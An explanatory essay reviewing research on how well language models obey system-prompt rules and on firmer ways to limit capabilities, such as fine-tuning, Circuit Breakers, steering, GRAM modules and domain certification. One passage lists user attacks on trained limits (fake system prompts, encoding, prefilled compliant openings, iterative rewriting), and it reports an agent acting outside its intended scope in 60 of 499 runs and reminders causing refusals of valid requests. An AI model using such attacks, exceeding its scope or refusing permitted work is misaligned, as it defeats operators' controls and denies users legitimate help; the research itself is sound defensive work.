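The best-known result on long conversations comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which tested how well models complete a task described over several turns, not whether they keep following an instruction. Across six kinds of task, performance averaged 39% lower than when models received the same information all at once, and all the leading models tested did worse. Laban and Hayashi attribute some of the fall to lower ability and much more to lower reliability, meaning that results varied more between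 attempts. A model that went wrong early usually failed to recover.

That experiment shows that a model handles instructions worse when they arrive in pieces. It included no standing rule for the model to lose track of, so the result matters more to a user who explains a project bit by bit than to an operator who states the whole rule at the start. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also dispute the explanation. They argue that the models misread what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do it, and report that a method aimed at this mismatch recovered much of the lost performance.

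Training can also help models use information that arrives over several turns. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) had models of three to fourteen billion parameters learn from their own answers to the complete description. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance when the information came in pieces. Chen and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that even frontier models still performed worse in that setting than in a single turn. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists deliberate multi-turn attacks better than its predecessors.

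### Is attention spread too thin?

A common explanation for drift is that a long conversation leaves less attention for the system prompt. Every new token competes for a share of each head's fixed total of attention. Suppose an instruction has m tokens, each with a score of s, and the rest of the conversation has n tokens, each with a score of 0. The instruction's share of the attention is

a = m·e^s / (m·e^s + n).

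In an invented example, m·e^s is 1,000. The instruction then gets half the attention when the conversation has 1,000 other tokens, 10% when it has 9,000, and 1% when it has 99,000.

The loss is avoidable because the scores depend on the content. Raising s by only 2.4 would bring the share back from 1% to 10%. A network could learn to do that for system prompts, to different degrees in different heads.

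The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive at best. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Gong and Zhang on small transformers that had to report whether each item in a stream matched the one n steps back. Attention became more spread out as n grew, and the researchers linked this to the models' limited memory, but this is only a correlation in small models. In a 2024 test with dialogues of up to 20 turns, repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. Repetition would help equally whether attention was spread too thin or models simply favour recent text.

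Other results suggest that the content of the added text matters at least as much as its length. Wang and Sun had models read a stream of updates to named values and report the latest value for each name. With input length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two names to below 5% with 46. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with format rules in the system message. The average score fell from 83.5 to 79.6 with one earlier exchange that agreed with the rule, to between 59.5 and 68.9 with one that conflicted with it, and to 17.7 with a conflicting instruction in the user's latest message.

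Those conversations were only two turns long, so they can't rule out that length alone has an effect over fifty turns. But they fit the arithmetic of odds better than simple fading, since a few contrary words outweighed a larger amount of neutral text. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would raise the attention that heads give to the system prompt late in a long conversation and check whether the model obeyed it again.

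Operators can use the finding about repetition whatever its cause, because software can reinsert the rule every few turns without the user seeing it. The reminders in the scoping experiments worked much the same way, but some of them also made models refuse valid requests.

### How many rules fit in one prompt?

System prompts tend to grow because operators add rules after mistakes. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) uses a test called IFScale to measure how well models follow instructions as the number of instructions increases. The prompt asks for a business report and lists between 10 and 500 words that the report must contain, each as a separate instruction. A program then counts how many of those words appear.

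The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when the list had 500. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined, while GPT-4.1 lost accuracy steadily and Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped early to a low level. Models mostly left words out instead of using a wrong form. They were also more likely to include words near the top of the list, especially when it had 150 to 200 words. With 300 or more, the failures were spread fairly evenly across the list, so putting the important rules first helps less in a very long prompt.

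Some of the decline may come from the task itself. When the list had 500 words, o3 wrote reports of only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. The words would have been easier to fit into a longer report.

Current models do much better than these figures suggest. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, reran the test in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It reproduced the earlier curves for three of the old models, but new models included all 500 words, so it had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000. GPT 5.5 dipped once at 4,000 but included 99% at 5,000. Above 5,000, it sometimes stopped and explained that the report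 was impractical.

Including a word is an unusually easy rule to follow, however, because it needs no judgement and only has to be satisfied once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing short essays under one to twelve constraints. The constraints were of 36 kinds, such as avoiding a letter, writing exactly three paragraphs or limiting the length of every word. A program checked each constraint and counted a reply as a success only if it met all of them.

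By that standard, GPT-5.5 succeeded less than half the time once it had seven constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models at three or fewer. The average chance of meeting any one constraint in a prompt with k of them followed

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1).

With eight constraints, this gives about 41% for each constraint, but models met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting every constraint is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one. The pooled figures don't quite fit this, since eight independent constraints, each met 41% of the time, would all be met less than 0.1% of the time, presumably because the average mixes strong models with weak ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to mark where their essay began and ended, so problems with extracting the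 answer may also have lowered their scores.

GPT-5.5 can thus keep track of thousands of words and still fail a prompt with seven rules. This is partly due to scoring. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 words omits about 50 of them, and would fail if it had to include every word. The kind of rule also matters. With each added constraint, the success rate for structural constraints, such as an exact number of sentences, fell by twice as large a share of its initial value as the rate for vocabulary rules. The rate for rules that need only a single decision hardly fell.

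This is mildly encouraging for an operator who wants to exclude a subject. Kutomanov also describes a 2026 study by Mittal in which models had to obey rules while solving a second, harder task. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while compliance with requirements for the end of the answer fell most, by up to 50%. When a prompt also contains a demanding task, a ban on programming should therefore hold better than a rule to finish every reply with a disclaimer, although neither study tested bans on whole subjects.

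Vasileva found that planning before writing made no difference, and that letting the model correct itself or make five attempts moved the breaking point by only one or two constraints. In another study that Kutomanov reviews, Eliav varied the format of the rule list and its place in the prompt. With 80 rules, almost every reply from each of five models broke at least one rule, however the list was presented.

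Kutomanov's own experiment uses rules that are mostly alike. The prompt contains a meaningless text and a list of rules that each replace one word with another, so every replacement is either right or wrong. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules. When the rules applied to every word of the text, it maintained that accuracy with only 18 or 19 rules. The number of rules a model can follow reliably therefore depends on how often each one applies, and a rule that matters in one conversation in a thousand may reduce that number less than one that governs every sentence.

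### Does the exact wording matter?

Early chat models could be very sensitive to a prompt's formatting. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts that changing spacing, capital letters and separators, without changing the meaning, moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points in the worst case, LLaMA-2-13B. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the median spread for GPT-3.5 across 53 tasks was 6.4 points.

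Newer studies disagree about how much of this sensitivity remains. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports score shifts of 30 points from changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using twelve templates, and concluded that much of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. A program that looks for one exact string marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently, and a new template often changes the phrasing.

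That explanation works better for exam questions than for rules. If an operator asks for fewer than 50 words, an exact count is the right test. Kutomanov reports that Dong and colleagues rewrote instruction-following tasks in several close variants, some with a distracting addition, and gave credit only if the model solved them all. Even the most robust model, GPT-5, scored 18.3% lower, and the largest drop was 61.8%.

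Those figures overstate the effect of wording, because requiring success on every variant lowers the score even if all the variants are equally hard. A model that passes each of five variants 96% of the time, independently, passes all five about 82% of the time, a 15% drop even though wording has no effect. To separate the effect of wording from chance, researchers would have to repeat the same wording as many times as they vary it.

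Replacing an instruction with a firmer one, rather than an equivalent one, clearly helps. In Zhang and colleagues' writing tasks, a stricter system message raised the average score under conflict from 28.3 to 50.6. A stricter user message lowered it to 10.4, although the user's tone should make no difference under the hierarchy.

Firmer instructions still improve compliance in newer models. McCauley and colleagues compared a plain rule with a version that added an instruction to ignore override attempts and covered tricks such as encoding the answer. Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Among the published examples, Qwen 3 235B gained the most, rising from 33.1% to 70.6%, while GPT 5.4 rose from 98.4% to 100%. When the researchers also specified the exact refusal to use, the average fell to 85.0%. Replies then had to give that refusal as well as follow the rule, so the drop doesn't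 mean that more models broke the rule.

Stating a limit explicitly also matters for agents. OpenAI reports that in simulated cybersecurity challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra acted outside its intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

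## What limits capabilities more firmly than a prompt?

Rewording or repeating a rule can make a model follow it more often, but the operator still depends on the model following that rule over conflicting text. Developers can also train the model to refuse, screen requests with a classifier, or remove part of the network. An operator comparing these methods with a prompt needs to know whether the limit holds for unanticipated kinds of request, whether it makes permitted work worse, and whether the capability remains in the model, where someone might bring it out again.

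### Six ways to keep a small model on its subject

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compares a system prompt with five stronger methods of scoping a model, which means getting it to answer relevant requests and refuse all others. Its replies to relevant requests must also stay as good as before.

Their two-sentence system prompt told the model to answer only requests about a named task, such as sentiment analysis (judging whether a review is positive), and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. The other five methods kept this prompt and added something to it.

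Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on relevant requests with correct answers and on irrelevant requests with the fixed refusal. It minimised

L = L_gen + λ·L_rej,

where L_gen measures how badly the model predicts the correct answers, L_rej measures how badly it predicts the refusals, and λ was 1. Preference training used the same requests but gave the model a preferred and a rejected reply to each.

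The probe classifier left the model unchanged. It used the model's activations on the request, averaged over the text at each layer, to determine whether the model should answer.

Circuit Breakers, a method that Zou and colleagues developed in 2024 to block dangerous replies, trains the activations directly. For relevant requests, it penalises any change from the original activations. For irrelevant ones, the penalty is

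max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where h and h′ are the activations before and after training. The penalty reaches zero once the two are at right angles, and by then the model can no longer produce sensible text. Asked to write a letter to its younger self, a model trained this way produced "words words TV" and then repeated "TV". Yunis and colleagues counted such output as a refusal, but a company would have to replace it with something a customer could read. The last method was fine-tuning followed by Circuit Breakers.

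The experiments used 2,048 relevant and 2,048 irrelevant requests, and tested Mistral-7B, Granite-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The system prompt was inadequate on all three, and the best alternative varied by model. The table shows a fuller test on Mistral-7B. The figure before each slash is for a model allowed to do six kinds of language task, and the one after is for a model allowed to do only school mathematics and program execution (working out what a described function returns). "Familiar" requests are of kinds the model was trained to refuse.

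| Method | Permitted requests refused | Familiar off-topic refused | Unfamiliar off-topic refused | Score on permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% / 16% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% | 0.25 / 0.15 |
| Fine-tuning | 1% / 0% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% | 0.46 / 0.26 |
| Preference training | 1% / 1% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% | 0.21 / 0.23 |
| Probe classifier | 19% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% | none |
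| Circuit Breakers | 10% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% | 0.25 / 0.14 |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% / 26% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 64% | 0.46 / 0.27 |

Every trained method did far better than the prompt on the kinds of off-topic request used in training. On other kinds, fine-tuning did worse than the prompt in one of the two settings, with a refusal rate of 28% compared with 42%. An operator who tested the fine-tuned model only on the kinds used in training would have seen a 95% refusal rate and greatly overestimated how often it would refuse other off-topic requests.

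Fine-tuning worked best for permitted requests. The fine-tuned model almost never refused them, and its score rose by more than 70% in both settings. Part of that gain is probably superficial, because the score for most tasks measures word overlap with a reference answer, and fine-tuning teaches the model to phrase answers as the dataset does. With Circuit Breakers, the model refused exactly as many permitted requests as with the system prompt alone. This is expected, because the training objective preserves the model's behaviour on these requests, including its mistakes.

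These results understate how well a prompt can constrain a model, because the prompt was much shorter than the ones in the BankHelper experiments and the models were small ones from 2023 and 2024. Newer models follow rules about the permitted topic much more reliably.

### Why varied refusals help fine-tuning

Fine-tuning probably did poorly because the model was trained to refuse too few kinds of request. Yunis and colleagues trained the language-task model to refuse only mathematics problems and program execution, according to the experimental details in the paper's extended version. The unfamiliar requests were exam-style questions and general requests, such as one for a lunch recipe. A model can fit that training data perfectly by learning to refuse anything that looks like mathematics, which wouldn't lead it to refuse a recipe request. When the researchers swapped the permitted and refused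 tasks, the model was trained to refuse six kinds of request, and its refusals of unfamiliar requests rose from 28% to 52%.

The permitted tasks also changed in that comparison, so it isn't clean evidence. A better experiment permitted only sentiment analysis throughout and varied how many kinds of task were refused. The total number of refused examples stayed at 2,048, so adding more kinds left fewer examples of each. Fine-tuned models still became much better at refusing unfamiliar requests as the variety grew. With many kinds of refused task, "refuse everything except sentiment analysis" becomes a simpler rule than a list of everything to refuse.

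Circuit Breakers had the advantage when the examples varied little, but lost it as they became more varied. Yunis and colleagues suggest this is because it is hard to push the activations for many different kinds of request away from their original directions at once. The method was also hard to tune, because small changes in the number of training steps greatly changed its results and the best layers to target differed between models. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get.

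For the cooking company, this means collecting many kinds of off-topic requests, even if it has only a few of each. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. A model could also learn a limit as narrow as summarising news and refusing to summarise anything else, although fine-tuning did this well only when the refused examples included other kinds of summary.

### Attacks on a trained limit

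Yunis and colleagues also attacked their Mistral models with methods an ordinary user could try. They inserted a fake system prompt, encoded the request, put a permitted exchange before the forbidden one, added the opening words of a compliant answer, and had another model rewrite the request repeatedly until it worked. The system prompt and fine-tuning both resisted these attacks poorly. No method was close to perfect, but Circuit Breakers, alone or after fine-tuning, gave the best balance between blocking forbidden requests and accepting valid ones. The probe was also strong but rejected more valid requests.

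One possible reason is that fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's activations mainly at the last few tokens of the prompt, whereas Circuit Breakers changed them throughout the text. If refusal depends only on the end of the prompt, a user who controls the words there has a good chance of preventing it. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across a few methods. The correlation was much weaker for unfamiliar requests, where Circuit Breakers changed the activations less.

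None of these experiments tested whether the refused skills were still in the model. The training used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable matrices. Anyone who has the weights and can delete those matrices can recover the original model. The probe didn't change the model at all. These methods are therefore firmer forms of suppression, and they suit the cooking company because its customers never have access to the weights.

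### Training that depends on a prompt

Yunis and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing, so the refusals their models learned may partly depend on it. Training can tie a behaviour to the text that accompanies it. In 2025 Tan and colleagues used this effect to stop models from picking up unwanted habits, a technique called inoculation prompting. In one experiment, every training reply was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but answered in English when the line was removed. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so producing it required little change to the weights.

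An operator could train a model to stick to cooking only when the prompt contains a certain line, so that the same weights could serve other customers. But the limit might weaken if somebody later edited that line. Training on the instruction hierarchy teaches the model to obey whatever rule the operator writes, so the limit doesn't depend on one particular line.

Chat software wraps each message in the same template tokens, such as the markers that show whose turn it is. According to the Piggyback Hypothesis, proposed in June 2026, trained behaviour can attach to these tokens and spread through them to subjects that were not in the training data. If a model is trained to refuse off-topic requests, this could help extend the refusal to unfamiliar off-topic requests, but it could equally extend it to permitted ones, because the same template surrounds both.

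### Prompts against edits to the activations

Another alternative is to steer the model by editing its activations while it runs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of activation edit with prompting and fine-tuning on versions of Gemma 2 with two and nine billion weights. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into cleaner units, were not competitive. Methods based on activations were better at detecting whether a concept was present.

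*Steering LLMs?* (2026) later disputed part of that ranking. It uses AxBench's ratings on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, and its full title includes the claim that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". This strengthens the case for one kind of activation edit, but it doesn't by itself overturn the result for prompts.

AxBench tests how well a method brings a concept into the model's text. A prompt is good at that because it can name the concept. An operator's limit, however, has to keep subjects out, and only for some requests.

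On that harder task, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, got the opposite result. They worked with vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and tried to make four of them answer questions on one school or university subject and refuse the rest. To find a direction for refusal, they ran the model on off-topic questions with and without the opening of a refusal, such as "Sorry,", attached. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is the steering vector:

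s = average(h with refusal) − average(h without refusal).

Adding s to every request would make the model refuse everything. A small additional network therefore predicts how far to shift the activations for each input, with a gate that is meant to leave permitted questions alone. The network was also trained so that its average shift for permitted questions was at right angles to its average shift for off-topic ones. One model with biology as its permitted subject refused 97% of biology questions without this right-angle condition and almost none with it.

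The table shows the range of results across six choices of subject and four models, as judged by people.

| Method | Off-topic questions refused | Permitted questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0% to 28.5% | 0% to 35% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.5% to 100% | 0% to 46.5% |
| Trained steering | 79.5% to 99.5% | 0% to 10.5% |

In tests by Yang and colleagues, models refused more off-topic questions with trained steering than with fine-tuning in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and subject. However, the researchers used only 200 permitted and 200 off-topic questions for training, which may be too few for fine-tuning.

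The conflict with AxBench is smaller than it looks. Several of these vision-language models had little safety training and were poor at obeying any instruction to refuse, which limited what a prompt could achieve. They are also much older than the best current models. The steering method learned from labelled examples of what to refuse, while the prompt contained only a written rule. A simpler steering method, which took its vector from the effect of a system prompt, also failed badly, refusing at most 33.5% of off-topic questions. Training on examples and applying the edit selectively seem to matter more than whether the method acts on text or on activations. The test questions also came from the same collections as the training questions, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar requests.

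### Deciding where a network learns something

All of these methods start with a model that already has the unwanted capability. Filtering the training data avoids this, because the model never learns the material. But a developer who wants one model with virology and another without it has to train them separately.

A way around this began with Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. Ordinary training works backwards from the prediction error and adjusts every weight according to its gradient. Gradient routing blocks some of the gradients, depending on the text, so that only chosen parts of the network learn from it. For an activation a and a mask m, training replaces a with

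m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient backwards. The sum always equals a, so the network's prediction doesn't change. If m is 0, the weights that produced a learn nothing from this text by way of that activation.

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights, directing what it learned from 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so it damaged permitted work at least as badly. Brief extra training on general text repaired most of the damage. Even after the researchers then retrained the model on two virology documents, its error on virology text remained 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 on general text. The difference was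 almost as large when they excluded the 20 words from the measurement, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words.

The routed region also learned related material that nobody had labelled. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the learning for the word "California" to a single activation. That activation also became associated with words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", an effect they call absorption. Once a region has learned something useful for a subject, it helps predict related text, so the rest of the network has less error left to learn from.

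### How GRAM builds removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) developed this idea into gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. The studies of ordinary models found no self-contained part for programming, but GRAM creates such parts by setting in advance where the network will learn each subject.

Each layer of a GRAM model has a large core MLP block and a small extra one, called a module, for each restricted domain. The layer's output is

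h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. The developer sets the switches, so GRAM, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, needs no router.

When a training batch is labelled as general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. In a fraction of these batches, a randomly chosen module is also on and learns too, which teaches the model to handle general text with or without a module. In tests on children's stories, never turning on a module for general text lowered general performance whenever a module was on. Turning one on in every general batch made the core depend on the modules, so performance fell when they were off.

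When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module predict the text together, and the module always learns from it. The shared weights, which include the attention heads and the core MLP blocks, learn from only some of these batches, each with a probability of one half in the main experiment. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler version in which the shared weights are frozen for all restricted text. That would isolate the subject better but make the model worse. In the tests on stories, letting the shared weights learn from every restricted batch instead of none improved general performance from 0.90 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 matches an ordinary model, but it also raised performance on removed subjects from 0.69 to 0.89.

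The developer can remove the virology module after training by setting its switch to 0 in every layer or deleting its weights. No prompt can restore a deleted module.

### Measuring what is gone

The scale in those tests is the compute ratio. Roland and colleagues train an ordinary model on all the data and record its prediction error on each domain as training proceeds. They then find the point at which the ordinary model had the same error as the model under test. If L(s) is the ordinary model's error after s steps, the ratio is

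CR = L⁻¹(error of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final error of the ordinary model).

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. If a GRAM model without its virology module predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 6,000 steps, its ratio is 0.6.

A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that 40% of the knowledge is gone, because training reduces error quickly at first and slowly later. If error fell in proportion to s^(−0.1), for instance, a ratio of 0.6 would correspond to an error only about 5% higher. The measure is useful because small improvements late in training take a lot of compute, but it can make a modest loss of skill look large.

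The first test used two million children's stories on 48 topics, with a separate module for each of four topics, including alien encounters. The table compares GRAM with data filtering, with LoRA adapters trained separately on top of a filtered model, and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted material. The last column gives the ratio for removed topics after a simulated attacker trained the model further on a small sample of material about them.

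| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering on every measure. MaxEnt looked fairly good until the attack restored nearly everything, so it had mostly suppressed the topics. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires ordinary English. In one example, a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound. The GRAM model had him meet an alien when the alien module was on, and find tiny robots in the fields when it was off.

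### Four dual-use domains

The more realistic test used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four restricted domains. Three of these were virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, which are dual-use because the same knowledge can help or harm. The fourth was code in Lisp, a relatively rare programming language that represented a company's private code. The general data included scientific papers in the same format so that a model could not do well on virology merely by knowing how papers look.

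GRAM again performed about as well as filtering did on general text, retained domains and removed domains. In the simulated attack, the researchers trained each model for up to 200 passes over half a million tokens from a removed domain. GRAM and the filtered models resisted the attack about equally well, while most of MaxEnt's effect disappeared. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary, and expect that someone with much more data could partly restore a domain even in a filtered model.

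Filtering required five training runs to produce five versions of the model, one with no restricted domain and four with one each. GRAM needed a single run, with the same amount of computing as an ordinary model, and its four modules can be turned on or off in 16 combinations. Turning on all four at once, which never happened in training, left virology performance unchanged. Adding four LoRA adapters together made the model worse in every domain.

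Labels are a weakness because nobody can mark every virology passage in billions of pages. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in a test with smaller models. With filtering, the unlabelled virology stayed in the general data, and the ratio for removed domains was 0.85. GRAM, which kept all its modules on for unlabelled text, had a ratio of 0.60 but slightly lower general performance (0.96 against 0.99). Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller for this test, and they removed labels at random. Real labelling mistakes would probably be concentrated in unusual passages, which might be harder for the modules to absorb.

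GRAM matched filtering at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, in tests that kept virology and removed the other domains. The gap between retained and removed domains widened as the models grew. However, the two largest sizes had only one training run each, and a change in the training procedure made GRAM's score on retained virology unusually high at 5 billion. Roland and colleagues note in their summary that the ratios are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones.

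### What GRAM costs

Running GRAM with one module on adds at most 10% to the active weights in the MLP blocks. The developer has to store all four modules, which together add about 200 million weights to an 800-million-weight model. GRAM also makes training more complicated, which Roland and colleagues think may put off leading developers. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

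The developer must also choose the restricted domains before training begins, so the cooking company could not ask for a new module afterwards. GRAM would suit the company badly in any case, because it removes a few named subjects and keeps the rest, while the company wants to allow only a few subjects. GRAM fits cases such as pathogen research, where a vetted laboratory needs a capability that other users should not have.

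The evidence for that use has important gaps. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they could help somebody carry out a task. Nobody yet knows whether instruction tuning, which every chat assistant needs, would preserve the separation. Some dangerous skills may overlap so heavily with ordinary biology that no method can separate them. Users can also supply knowledge that was removed from a network. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

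### A limit set for each request

GRAM's switches are fixed for a deployment. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit that can change with every request and needs no special training from the start. It applies least privilege, the computer security principle of giving each user only the access a task requires.

They replace selected weight matrices in a finished model with a sum of simple parts,

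W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g,

where each b is a column of numbers, each a is a row, and g is the number of parts in use. At the highest setting, the sum approximates the original matrix. At g = 2, whatever the input, the matrix can output only combinations of b₁ and b₂. After some further training to make the low settings usable, a program monitors each request, and a decision rule picks the setting. Ideally it picks the lowest average g that still achieves a required level of performance.

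In a small model with one billion weights, lowering g reduced accuracy at checking whether brackets balance, starting with hard examples. In a model half that size, Rauba and colleagues found combinations of layers where lowering g made the model worse at chemistry, or at both chemistry and biology, with little damage to other subjects. Probes could recover much less information from the activations at low g, so the model wasn't only refusing to answer.

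The method guarantees mathematically only that, at setting g, each altered matrix has at most g independent output directions, whatever the prompt. Operators have to test which skills are lost with the missing directions, and a different wording might still reach a skill through those that remain. Rauba and colleagues warn that adaptive prompts or further training may recover a suppressed capability, and that the method does not guarantee safety on its own. If the decision rule relies on the user's words, a user may also be able to obtain a higher setting by changing what they write.

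### A bound that holds for every prompt

Domain certification, which Emde and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives a guarantee about the output instead. It uses a second, smaller model, called the guide, that is trained only on text from the permitted domain. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so the user can't influence it.

The main model proposes a reply y to a prompt x. Software then compares the probability L(y | x) that the main model gave the reply with the probability G(y) that the guide gives it. It releases the reply only if

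L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where N is the number of tokens in the reply and k sets how strict the test is. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to T times, and the system refuses if every attempt fails. In any one attempt, the chance of releasing a particular reply can't exceed 2^(kN) × G(y), because the software blocks the reply whenever the main model makes it likelier than that. Over T attempts,

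P(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the bound holds for every prompt, including one that an attacker has spent months perfecting.

In an invented example, replies are 100 tokens long, k = 3 and T = 4. The main model gives a certain recipe a probability of 2^(−100) and the cooking guide gives it 2^(−250). The ratio is 2^150, below the limit of 2^300, so the customer gets the recipe. A user then prompts the main model to write a Python program, which also has a probability of 2^(−100) under that model. The guide was not trained on code and gives the program 2^(−1000). The ratio is 2^900, so the software blocks it. No prompt can raise the chance of that exact program being returned above 2^(−698).

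The certificate covers particular texts, but a forbidden subject can take an enormous number of forms. Adding up the bounds for a set of replies of the same length gives T × 2^(kN) times the guide's total probability for the set, which is informative only if that total is extremely small. The guide also has to recognise all the permitted work. If a customer asks a sensible cooking question whose answer is unlike anything in the guide's training data, the software will block the answer. The main model can still write the program as well as before, and may do so on every attempt, but the software doesn't pass it on.
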